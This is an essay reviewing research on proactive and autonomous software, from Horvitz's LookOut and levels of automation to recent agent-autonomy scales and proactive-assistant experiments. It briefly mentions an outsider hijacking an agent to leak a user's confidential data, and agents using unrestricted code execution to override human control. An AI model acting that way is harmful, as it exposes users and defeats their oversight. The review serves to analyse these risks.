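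But the two sides had not settled who may start an action. Disk compression adapts without calling for the user's attention, whereas Firefly told people, without being asked, about other users they might like to talk to. When a questioner asked Shneiderman how much autonomous behaviour direct manipulation allows, he declined to discuss it in those terms and said he favoured automation that makes users more productive while they keep control and responsibility. When asked what he disliked about agents, he called for experiments on real users doing real tasks. Neither side presented an experiment comparing the two approaches on the same task. The closest was Shneiderman's finding that people searched faster with sliders like the FilmFinder's than with typed questions in ordinary English, but that comparison did not test proactive suggestions.

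Maes and Shneiderman also disagreed about responsibility. Maes thought that people should answer for their agents as they do for any software that runs on their behalf. Shneiderman wanted users to see enough of what an agent was doing to supervise it. He was disturbed that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision among its topics. In 2020 he published a model that treats human control and computer automation as separate scales, so that a system can have high levels of both.

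### Context-aware systems

Since the early 1990s, other researchers had been putting computers in rooms, pockets and clothing, where sensors could supply the kind of information Maes's agents took from web pages and email. They called a system "context-aware" if it detected its surroundings and adjusted to them. In *The Human Experience*, Abowd, Mynatt and Rodden (2002) described this work sympathetically. Existing systems mostly used a person's identity and location, and the three researchers wanted to add the time, what the person was doing and why. They considered the reason for an action even harder to detect than the action, and suggested starting with body temperature, heart rate and the skin's electrical response.

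Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, both at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that software could not rely on sensing and inference to act on people's behalf, because sensors cannot detect some of the facts that matter most and no program can reliably infer them. An air conditioner can measure a room's temperature but cannot tell when the room is too hot, since that depends on who is in it and whether they have just been for a run. A system can record that an assistant works for a manager, but not whether the manager trusts him or what the manager trusts him with.

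They concluded that a system that acts on inferences must be able to show people what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it, which they called "intelligibility". An ordinary thermostat is somewhat intelligible. If the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is sweltering, the owner can work out that the air conditioner is broken. Hiding the thermostat and removing its numbers wouldn't affect the machinery, but the owner could no longer diagnose the fault. The parent whose heating followed a cancelled meeting needed the same kind of help, and a line on the display naming the calendar entry would have been enough.

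Bellotti and Edwards used "accountability" to mean that people should answer to each other for what they do through such a system, so others must be able to see who is acting. They knew of problems that arose when people could not see this. One of them discovered that an experimental system at a Xerox laboratory had been tracking her movements before she volunteered to use it. At Apple, researchers tried playing a sound whenever somebody opened a colleague's shared folders. Some owners were disturbed to hear how often strangers went through their folders, even though they had chosen to share them.

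They also proposed a rule for deciding how much control to leave with the user:

- if there is only slight doubt about what she wants, the system may act, but she must have an effective way to correct it;
- if the doubt is significant, the system must ask her to confirm the action first;
- if there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer her a choice.

They applied it to the automatic correction in Microsoft Word, which usually made the right change but infuriated most people they knew. They thought the changes themselves were less of a problem than how hard it was for users to stop or reverse them. The rule is useful, but it accounts only for how likely a mistake is, not how serious it would be. A mail program that estimates a 98 per cent chance that its user wants to send a letter of resignation should still ask her first. The rule also assumes that the system can estimate its own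 uncertainty, which it may be unable to do if it misreads the situation.

Bellotti and Edwards were partly objecting to engineers' proposal to separate the components that gather and interpret sensor data from the application that acts on the results, so that other programs could use the same components. Such an application might receive the conclusion "a meeting is under way" without any record of how another component reached it. If the user was only eating lunch in the meeting room, the application could not show her what had led to the mistake.

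### The phone in the theatre

Erickson (2002), an interaction designer, thought that the name was misleading in *Some Problems with the Notion of Context-Aware Computing*. A phone might detect that it is motionless, in the dark and surrounded by noise, but a person in the same seat knows that she is at the theatre, and therefore when to talk, clap and leave. Erickson gave examples of what happens when systems act without this understanding. A man stops his rented car and gets out to buy a newspaper, and the car locks him out because it detects a closed door and a running engine. A screensaver comes on while a saleswoman is finishing her pitch, because the software treats the computer as unused.

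Engineers respond to such failures by adding rules. Erickson had heard that rental cars now waited until the driver pressed the accelerator or there was weight on the driver's seat. This would have prevented the problem for the man with the newspaper, but it would still have failed if a large dog had been sitting in the driver's seat. Each new rule prevents some errors but also makes the car's behaviour harder to understand, so people find the next error more puzzling.

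Erickson wanted computers to report what they detect and leave the interpretation to people. In his example, someone who phones a colleague called Lee hears a recording saying that Lee has been motionless in a dim, noisy place for 45 minutes. The caller can ring anyway or leave a message. He may misjudge whether Lee can be interrupted, but he will judge better than the phone would, and he bears some responsibility for any interruption.

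Erickson's proposal has two drawbacks that he did not discuss. It would give information about Lee's surroundings to anyone with his number, which is the kind of disclosure that Bellotti and Edwards wanted people to control. It would also require the caller's attention every time. That is reasonable for a phone call, but nobody could give the same attention to a thousand sensors, so the proposal would not work for the cases that Tennenhouse had most in mind.

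### Proactive people

In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (Rogers, 2006), Yvonne Rogers, then at Indiana University, asked whether people would want such systems even if they worked. She was answering Mark Weiser, who had worked at Xerox and wanted computers to be everywhere but stay out of the way. In his best-known illustration, when a woman called Sal stirs in bed, her alarm clock asks whether she would like coffee. Rogers compared Sal's life to that of a Victorian aristocrat whose invisible servants had everything ready for her. She counted Tennenhouse's proactive computing as part of the same programme.

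Much of Rogers's criticism was that the programme had achieved little. For example, IBM's BlueEyes project had aimed to build computers that could see and feel as people do, and its website listed among its achievements a television that turned on when somebody looked at it. Rogers pointed out that it would also turn on when someone looked up from a book and stared into space. She thought people's habits and motives vary so much that context-aware systems would probably succeed only in highly constrained settings.

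She also asked what would happen to people's ability to learn, remember and think if their surroundings did these things for them, and who should decide which activities to hand over. She wanted a shift from "proactive computing to proactive people", in which technology draws people further into what they are doing. In the Ambient Wood project, children explored a woodland with devices that let them hear sounds of biological processes and collect readings, which they discussed afterwards. For adults, she suggested tools that would help a grower judge the best time to spray or pick grapes.

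Rogers reported that evaluations of projects such as Ambient Wood were positive, with children absorbed in the work and understanding more. However, many of these projects needed a great deal of equipment and many researchers, and they concerned learning and play, in which the effort is much of the point. They do not show that people want household devices such as boilers to be more engaging. Rogers also acknowledged that disabled and elderly people have clear needs that monitoring can meet.

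### What better inference changes

Some of these objections were to software that guessed badly, and they apply less today. In 1997 Shneiderman doubted that vague statements of goals were usually effective instructions for a computer. As evidence against conversation with computers, he listed products that had tried it and disappeared. People now give language models loosely worded requests every day, and often get what they meant. Erickson's phone might still not recognise a theatre by its darkness and noise, but a program that could read the owner's email would find the ticket. Rogers's doubt that software could model people's intentions outside narrow settings is also much less justified now, although the guesses are not always right.

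Other objections apply however well a system infers what users want. Bellotti and Edwards mention a home in which one person keeps turning the heating up while another turns it down. A system that knew exactly what each of them wanted would still have to decide whose wish to follow. Similarly, if a manager has not yet made up her mind about her assistant, there is no decision for a program to infer. A good system might, however, recognise that it should ask people to make these choices.

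Privacy becomes a more serious problem as systems get better at inferring what people do. Rogers describes a residential home that fitted sensors to old people's beds to track changes in their weight. The sensors could also show how well someone slept, and a sudden large increase in weight would suggest that a second person had got into the bed. A system accurate enough to detect this might report it to the family.

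The demand that users be able to predict what software will do is harder to assess. If an assistant nearly always does what its user would have wanted, she can predict it well enough without knowing how it works, much as an employer can rely on a good secretary. This weakens Shneiderman's claim that an adaptive system must be unpredictable. But when the assistant goes wrong, she will have little idea why. Erickson's worry about long lists of rules applies even more strongly to a language model, which has no list she could read. A language model can give her a fluent explanation of what it did, but the explanation would also have to be true to count as intelligibility in Bellotti and Edwards's sense.

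Whether people lose something by handing a task to software depends on why they were doing it. A viewer who gets an excellent film recommendation loses nothing she wanted to keep. Software that writes a student's essay flawlessly defeats the purpose of the assignment, and the better it infers what the teacher wants, the less the student learns.

### The argument against full autonomy

A more recent case for human control puts safety first. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, wrote as researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that risks to people increase as users cede control to an agent, and they rank systems by how much the model decides:

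| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
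| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

To support the claim about risk, they collected statements about agents from research papers, product marketing, surveys and news reports. They sorted these into values such as accuracy, consistency and safety, and considered how each level of autonomy would affect them. An inaccurate model that only chooses a tool may choose the wrong one. In a multi-step agent one error leads to another, and in a fully autonomous agent nothing limits how far the result can stray from what people wanted. Safety worried them most, partly because it affects other values. If an outsider hijacks an agent and makes it send out confidential information, the user may lose her privacy, money and reputation. They based this classification on reasoning and did not count accidents at each level.

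Their definition leaves some doubt about what they want to stop. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table leaves out this condition. Under the table, a programmer's agent that writes a small test and runs it inside a sealed copy of her project counts as fully autonomous, even though it stays within limits she has set. The text probably reflects their intent better, since they mainly fear agents that could use complete freedom over code to override human control.

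The main reply is that autonomy makes agents useful. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They say that agents are designed to be more helpful at each level because they need less guidance, and give the example of an agent that helps a blind person navigate busy staircases. But they argue that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. That balance depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and how people are involved, so they rule out the bottom row of the table without choosing among the others.

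Ceding control also may not always add risk. Antilock brakes take a decision away from the driver and make her safer, and the questioner in 1997 was right that users make mistakes too. But engineers can test brakes thoroughly because brakes do only one thing, whereas nobody can test in advance all the code an agent might write for itself. The argument that ceding control adds risk is therefore much stronger against such agents than against automation in general.

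Mitchell and colleagues treat proactivity as separate from an agent's level of autonomy, so they do not object to unrequested action as such. They would also allow much of what Tennenhouse proposed, since the policies that the human supervisors in his proposal set are predefined constraints. Their objection applies to the last step he contemplated, from supervised to "even unsupervised" computing.

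## The case for sharing the initiative

Mitchell and colleagues ruled out the most autonomous agents but did not choose among the rest. People who favour mixed initiative think nobody should choose one level of autonomy for a whole system, because the right level changes from one action to the next. A mail program may reasonably open the calendar without asking but wait for permission to send an invitation. It may also open the calendar for one message and not for the next.

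Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned this view into a method of calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), starting from the debate between Shneiderman and Maes two years earlier. In *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, from the same year, he argued for interweaving direct control with automated services instead of choosing between them. Mutlu still presented Horvitz's principles as the foundational framework for proactive systems when teaching interaction design at the University of Wisconsin in 2026.

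### LookOut

Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, which added scheduling help to Microsoft's mail and calendar program, Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that sorts documents by the words they contain. The developers trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

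Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether she wanted help, or acted without asking. When it acted, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which she could correct and save. If a message written yesterday proposed a meeting "tomorrow", LookOut entered today's date. If it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to her.

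Horvitz listed twelve principles for systems of this kind. Automation should offer real value over what users can achieve by direct manipulation. The system should allow for uncertainty about users' goals, consider where their attention is, weigh benefits against drawbacks before it acts, and ask users when a question would settle an important doubt. Users should be able to start and stop the service and improve on its results. Wrong guesses should do as little harm as possible, and a system that is unsure should do less but do it correctly. He also wanted systems to behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

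LookOut followed most of these fairly literally. If the user ignored a question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, then withdrew. She could call it by clicking an icon, or set it to act only when called. In one mode, an animated character asked its questions aloud and accepted "yeah" or "go away" as an answer. LookOut also recorded which messages led her to open the calendar, so that its estimates could improve.

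Horvitz described LookOut's design in detail but reported no trial comparing its users with people who scheduled by hand. His paper is therefore good evidence that engineers could build such a system, but much weaker evidence that it helped users.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

The calculation comes from decision theory. The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a message mentions lunch on Thursday. Opening the calendar is useful if the user wants to make an appointment, but otherwise the window covers what she is reading. The values below are invented for illustration, with 100 as the best result.

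| | She wants the calendar | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 100 | 0 |
| **Ask** | 80 | 70 |
| **Do nothing** | 40 | 100 |

A question bothers her a little whether or not she wants the calendar. Doing nothing when she wants the calendar still scores 40, because she can open it herself.

If *p* is the probability that she wants the calendar, then 1 − *p* is the probability that she does not, and the expected values are:

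- acting: 100*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 100*p*
- asking: 80*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 + 10*p*
- doing nothing: 40*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 60*p*

When *p* is close to zero, doing nothing is clearly best. As *p* rises, the value of doing nothing falls, and asking becomes equally valuable when 70 + 10*p* = 100 − 60*p*. This gives 70*p* = 30, so *p* is about 0.43. Acting becomes as valuable as asking when 100*p* = 70 + 10*p*, which gives 90*p* = 70, so *p* is about 0.78. The program should therefore do nothing below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above 0.78.

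If the program could not ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.625, where both choices are worth 62.5. Asking is worth about 76 at that point. Asking is useful when the program is unsure, as long as the questions do not annoy the user too much.

Now suppose the program can send an invitation to a client instead of opening a calendar, and an unwanted invitation counts as −300. If the other values stay the same, acting is worth 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*), or 400*p* − 300. This equals the value of asking when 390*p* = 370, so the threshold for acting rises to about 0.95. The lower threshold stays at 0.43, because the values of asking and doing nothing have not changed. At a probability of 0.9, the program should open the calendar without asking, since acting is worth 90 and asking 79. But it should ask before sending the invitation, because sending it without asking is worth only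 60.

The threshold for acting is *L*/(*L* + *G*). *L* is what the user loses if the program acts instead of asking and she did not want the action, and *G* is what she gains if she did want it. For the calendar, *L* is 70 and *G* is 20. For the invitation, *L* is 370 and *G* is still 20, because a correct guess only saves her from answering a question. The program would have to guess right more than 18 times to make up for one unwanted invitation.

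Errors that are easy to undo have the opposite effect. If the user can dismiss the calendar so easily that an unwanted one is worth 60 instead of 0, acting becomes better than doing nothing once the probability that the user wants it exceeds 0.40, and asking is never the best choice. The program should then sometimes act on a guess that is more likely to be wrong than right, so a designer may improve the program more by adding a good undo button than by making its guesses more accurate.

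Bellotti and Edwards had also divided cases into acting, asking and offering a choice, but only by the degree of doubt. Horvitz's calculation also counts the harm done by a wrong guess. In the earlier example, a program estimates a 98 per cent chance that its user wants to send her letter of resignation. With the values above for a correct guess and a question, if sending the letter by mistake is worth less than −910, the program should still ask first. A well-timed calendar window is worth 100 on this scale, so losing a job by accident is surely worse than −910.

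Horvitz gave LookOut default values for the six outcomes and let users change them, but he did not explain how he chose the defaults. He recognised that the values depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when she has a large screen. Failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, which is easier than valuing six outcomes but still amounts to a judgement about them. Someone who sets the threshold for acting at 0.95 is implying that, compared with asking, a wrong action loses 19 times as much as a right one gains.

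### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers divided control between people and machines long before LookOut, often in higher-stakes work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could remotely operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. Murky water and delayed signals made it hard for an operator to steer every movement, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the whole job alone. But a computer could handle short tasks, such as unscrewing a nut, while the operator planned, watched and took over when necessary.

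Their report is best known for a list of ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a revised version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
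4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only if she asks.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

LookOut was at level 1 when it did nothing, level 5 when it asked and level 7 when it opened the calendar, so it could change level several times while its user read her morning mail. The list doesn't cover which level is best or when to change. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

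A single level is also too coarse for a system that does several things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Suppose a client writes to ask for an hour's meeting next week, and the user has an email assistant set up like this:

| Function | What the assistant does | What the user does |
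|---|---|---|
| **Gathering information** | Reads all her messages and her calendar | Decides which accounts it may read |
| **Analysing it** | Works out what the client wants and when she is free | Nothing, unless the result looks wrong |
| **Deciding** | Proposes Tuesday at ten or Thursday at two | Chooses a time, or rejects both |
| **Acting** | Drafts the reply and sends it once she approves | Reads the draft and approves it |

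The assistant is highly automated in the first two functions and much less so in the others. Another assistant might read only the messages its user forwards, but answer them without showing her the replies. Someone who gave each assistant a single overall level of automation could easily rate them as similar, although the second is far more likely to embarrass its user in front of a client.

Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it, and can give them new things to coordinate. They therefore wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by its effects on the people involved, such as their workload and awareness of the situation, and then to consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

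This order matters for the email assistant. Automating gathering and analysis heavily can be risky even when the user still makes the decision. If the client wrote "any day but Tuesday" and the assistant missed it, the user sees two convenient times and has no particular reason to reread the message, so she decides without some of the information she needs to decide well.

Dividing a single function between person and computer can also worsen performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which people performed a changing control task at various levels of automation. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated the options together than when either generated them alone. People have to spend time reading the computer's options and comparing them with their own, so cooperation does not necessarily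 combine the strengths of both sides. This was a laboratory task, though, and it does not show that an email assistant should never suggest times.

### High automation with high control

On the ten-level list, the person always loses control as the computer gains it. In 2020 Shneiderman argued that this trade-off isn't necessary. He drew a chart with computer automation on one axis and human control on the other, and said designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

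A piano gives its player a great deal of control with almost no automation. An airbag is the reverse, because it has to inflate before anyone could decide whether to use it. A modern digital camera has a lot of both. It sets the exposure, focuses and steadies the picture, while the photographer frames the shot, sees roughly how it will look and can change the settings before taking it. The camera that blurred Wexelblat's pictures in 1997 also focused automatically, but he did not know what it was focusing on.

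Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high control can coexist is convincing for a whole device. A photographer has more control over her picture because the camera calculates the exposure for her. The claim is harder to apply to a single decision, where the camera's setting and the photographer's cannot both be used. The camera works well because it shows her the effect of its choices while she can still change them. A mail program that answers a client within a second of receiving a message does not give its user that chance, however many controls its designers put in the settings menu. High automation and high control can coexist if people have enough time and information to use the controls.

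Shneiderman thought the four-function model still treated full automation as the goal. That seems unfair, since Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered it as a way to decide how far to automate each function. Their model can also describe the camera as a device that automates focusing but leaves the choice of picture to a person. Shneiderman's chart is still useful to designers who assume that each new automatic feature must replace a control.

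### Levels based on the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) went back to a single scale but arranged it by what the user does. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Developers can therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

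They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

To show that the level is a matter of design, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer throughout. A user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. It could handle the request in five ways:

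| User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Operator** | Suggests searches and summarises reports while she does the research | She makes the plan and approves any action it suggests |
| **2. Collaborator** | Drafts a plan and reads reports while she analyses the data | She edits the plan and the results, and can take over its tasks |
| **3. Consultant** | Plans and does the research, asking for her advice and preferences | She comments, pauses it or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
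| **4. Approver** | Chooses the data and the report's format, stopping for passwords or consent to important steps | She approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| **5. Observer** | Finishes the report alone and works around any obstacles | She can read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues do not treat higher levels as better. They recommend the operator's role for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and the approver's role for tasks with many small decisions. A user who wants to learn something may prefer to collaborate even if the agent could do everything, which answers part of Rogers's concern about people losing skills. Feng and colleagues doubt that level 5 agents are usually worth the risk. Possible exceptions are agents in sealed test environments and work so complex that human intervention would make it worse.

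This scale can rank an agent very differently from the one Mitchell and colleagues used, which is based on what the model decides. A programming agent that writes code but waits for permission before running each piece belongs near the top of their table because it creates new code, but near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale because the user approves every action.

Other researchers soon adopted the roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes them as one of three ways to measure autonomy, alongside the agent's performance and its own role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is for organisations that build their own agents, uses the roles to help decide how strict controls should be.

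The roles are a weaker guide to proactivity. An agent may offer unrequested suggestions even at level 1, and one at level 5 may have started only because its user told it to. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) explicitly separates authority to start a task from authority to carry it out, divide it into parts or change how the collaboration works. It also lets an agent's level vary with the task and circumstances, which is closer to Horvitz's view than a permanent rating would be.

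Feng and colleagues nevertheless propose a kind of rating for agents, a certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. An independent body would test the agent and issue the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. For example, a group of only level 1 agents would be useless because they would all wait for instructions.

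In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it does well enough, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a person or another program helps a little more in each round until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. But this brings back the confusion Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid, since an agent may need help either because its developers made it wait for approval or because it is bad at the task. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone could therefore get a low autonomy rating, even though its user has no way to correct it.

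### What a level leaves out

Critics of levels object that they describe how much the user and the software each do, but not how they depend on each other. The email assistant can find a free hour only if the user keeps her calendar up to date, and she can choose sensibly only if it tells her about the client's conditions. Either of them can do their own part correctly and still cause a mistake, and a position on a ten-point scale would not show this dependence.

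Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make a similar objection to ranking AI agents on one ladder of autonomy. They distinguish the authority people have given a system, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly it affects the world. These can vary independently, and none of them measures ability, so a weak model may have much more authority than a strong one. They add that a programming agent limited to one project, with tests and a record of every change, may be easier to check than a more capable agent that clicks through someone's account.

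Jamieson and Skraaning also raised a practical objection, based on twenty years of studies in realistic simulators where operators ran complex industrial processes with automatic help. They reported that the models human factors researchers use had been of little value in predicting how well people and automation would perform. If they are right, a designer who has chosen a level of automation for each function still does not know whether the system will work.

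Defenders of levels can accept most of this without giving them up. A list of levels gives designers words for the options and can remind them of intermediate ones, such as a limited time to veto an action. Designers still have to try the system with its users to learn which option works. They can also write down what each side needs from the other at every step. For the email assistant, this would include showing the client's own words next to the proposed times. The criticism is more damaging to anyone who uses levels to measure safety. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger in the safety policies of AI companies. An agent that can earn money alone may look riskier than one that needs a single click of approval, but the risks are similar if users readily approve.

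### Guessed values

Horvitz's method is less precise than it looks because somebody has to make up the values it uses. Few people could say whether they would rate an unwanted calendar window at 0 or 20, and their answer might change during the day.

Some of these guesses can be slightly wrong without changing the results much. If an unneeded question is worth 60 instead of 70 in the calendar example, the program should ask between 0.50 and 0.75 instead of between 0.43 and 0.78. The advice changes only for messages near the boundaries, where the two best options are about equally good. A designer can also do without exact values by starting with a cautious threshold and adjusting it as users accept or reject what the program offers. This works for calendar windows, which come up often and do little harm, but not for actions as harmful as deleting a customer database.

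The estimate of *p* can cause more trouble than the values. Suppose a program reports a probability of 0.96 when it is right only 90 per cent of the time. It will send the invitation to the client because 0.96 is above the threshold of 0.95, but the true expected value of sending it is 60, compared with 79 for asking first. The more harmful an error would be, the closer the threshold gets to certainty and the harder it becomes to check the estimates. Telling whether a program is right 99 per cent or only 97 per cent of the time takes hundreds of similar cases. Rare and serious decisions seldom provide that many, so a fixed rule to ask before certain actions may be safer than a calculation.

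The values in Horvitz's calculation are also the user's own. He asked whether acting was better for her than not acting, so a client who receives a mistaken invitation counts only as far as she cares about him. A designer could include the client's interests, but would have to decide how much weight to give them, and no calculation can determine that weight.

### Many decisions in one task

LookOut made one fairly simple decision about each message. An agent that spends an hour researching a report or repairing a program makes a long series of decisions, and its early choices affect the later ones.

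Suppose a task has 50 steps, and at each step the agent estimates a 98 per cent chance that it is doing what its user wants. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so it never asks. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 50 steps right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. This would be tolerable if each mistake did only a small, separate amount of harm. But if one mistake ruins the whole result, and a ruined result counts as −300, the expected value of letting the agent run is about −154, so a rule that seemed sensible at each step leads to a bad decision about the whole task.

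If the software asked at all 50 steps, it would avoid many of the mistakes, but then the user might as well do the work herself. She may also start approving requests without reading them, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem for agents that need approval.

Advocates of mixed-initiative design reply that the calculation should apply to the whole task as well as to each step. Asking about the plan at the beginning is more useful than asking near the end, because it can prevent errors in everything that follows. The agent can then work alone on steps it can undo, and stop for approval before it sends, pays for or deletes anything. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user is a consultant while the agent is planning, and an approver afterwards. Horvitz's advice to do less under uncertainty also applies. For example, if the agent is unsure which of two reports the user wants, it can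 first write the section they have in common.

This still requires the agent to recognise which steps matter. Want and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they relied on systems to bring critical decisions to their users. Some harm also builds up through individually trivial steps, such as a hundred small purchases, and an agent that considers each one separately may never find a reason to stop. Foster's separate spending control would catch the purchases because it adds them up, but someone still has to foresee which totals need a limit.

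## Can software tell when unrequested action is welcome?

Horvitz's calculation helps a program choose between acting, asking and doing nothing, but the program first has to estimate what its user wants. Tennenhouse expected software to anticipate people's needs well enough to be useful, but Shneiderman doubted it. At the time, neither had a program that could reliably interpret ordinary email to test this on. Researchers now have such programs and have tried them on students, professional programmers and simulated users.

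### What the software must work out

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of glasses that record what their wearer sees, divides the problem into three parts: inferring what she needs, when the software can help without interrupting her, and what kind of help to give. The software can annoy her by getting any one of these wrong.

Suppose a user's calendar shows a trip on Friday. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds such an entry, checks a database for the supplies she will need, and looks in a file to see whether she has authorised a purchase. These facts may justify reminding her about the supplies but not buying them. The reminder would help on Monday but not once she is at the airport.

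The limits on acceptable help can be very narrow. In one of HALO's scenarios, a family's stored instructions permit a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One language model sent exactly that. Another retrieved the same instructions but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the human judge rejected its message as excessive.

Needs are also harder to infer from a general duty than from a specific one. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tested an assistant twice on the same videos, once with a stated objective and once with only a standing role, where it had to recognise for itself which events called for help. It timed its help less well with only the role, even after training. This matters because people usually imagine a proactive assistant as having a general duty, and a user who can state exactly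 what to watch for has already done much of the anticipating.

### What the software must see

Software can only infer from evidence whether unrequested action is welcome, and most of the useful evidence is private. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by university students. Its software captured the screen once a second and logged the time, active program and window title. At that rate, 500 hours produces 1.8 million images before duplicates are removed.

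The latest image of a user's screen often doesn't give an agent enough information. Tang and colleagues studied the ten minutes before a person turned to an AI system and found that the relevant screen could appear well before the request. They concluded that agents need a history of the user's activity. They also let an agent use the user's occupation, preferences and records of past behaviour.

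To protect privacy, the researchers used a model to look for sensitive material in the recordings. The volunteers reviewed their own recordings and decided what to keep, and fixed rules caught some of the sensitive material that remained. The researchers permanently deleted high-risk data. A working assistant cannot wait for such a review, because it has to process the screen before anyone can mark it as private.

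Access to a user's files and records seems to improve the help. In HALO, human judges accepted 59.0 per cent of the reminders that models issued after opening relevant files or database records, compared with 40.8 per cent of those issued without reading such content. The gap shrinks to about nine percentage points after allowing for differences between models and between situations. The remaining gap is only an association, but it suggests that users who keep their files closed should expect worse suggestions.

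She also cannot consent for everyone. Her mail contains other people's confidences, her calendar shows whom she meets, and smart glasses record whoever is in front of her. Location data can reveal a diagnosis, possibly hers or her mother's, if her phone is at a cancer clinic every Thursday afternoon. Processing the data on her device would keep it from the company, but not from an employer who owns the device. Bellotti and Edwards wanted people to see what information a system held about them, but people who appear in someone else's inbox have no display that shows them this.

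### What an interruption costs

Psychologists had measured some of the harms of badly timed interruptions long before language models. Oulasvirta and Salovaara (2004) reviewed this work in *A Cognitive Meta-Analysis of Design Approaches to Interruptions in Intelligent Environments*. Switching attention between tasks takes only seconds, but interruptions also make people more likely to forget or misremember what they were doing. They do most harm when someone is holding a lot in mind, for example while solving an unfamiliar problem.

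Interruptions can strain people without slowing their work, so a company that measures only output would miss the harm. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke interrupted people in a laboratory while they answered email. The interrupted participants finished sooner than the others, with no difference in quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. They had apparently compensated by working faster.

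In offices the delays can be much longer. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. People who responded to an alert spent nearly ten minutes on average on the task switches it caused, and another ten to fifteen before they returned to focused work on the original task. Some of this time was presumably well spent, since an alert may concern something more important than the task it interrupts.

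Oulasvirta and Salovaara made a similar point about a phone call from a dear friend, which can be delightful even in a meeting. They questioned whether minimising interruptions was the right aim. They also thought proactive computing could prevent some interruptions, because a system that makes routine decisions itself does not have to ask about them. For example, a heating system that correctly turns itself down interrupts nobody. Interruption research therefore applies mainly to software that offers, asks or reports. It is of little use for judging silent action, which causes its own problems when it is wrong.

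### Experiments with programmers

Programming is a favourable test for proactive help because the editor already contains most of the relevant evidence. The software can use the code, the error messages and the cursor position without needing access to the programmer's email.

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the experiments, with 65 students. Each student wrote Python for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, assigned at random. The standard proactive version treated a pause in typing as a sign that the student was planning. It offered suggestions after five seconds of inactivity, but at most once every 20 seconds. It also offered help immediately if a program failed.

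Compared with ordinary chat, all three proactive versions increased the percentage of tests that the students' code passed, by 12 to 18 per cent. Between 80 and 90 per cent of students preferred the two more restrained versions to ordinary chat, but only 47 per cent preferred the third, which cut the minimum wait from 20 seconds to five and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three. Students called it distracting and annoying.

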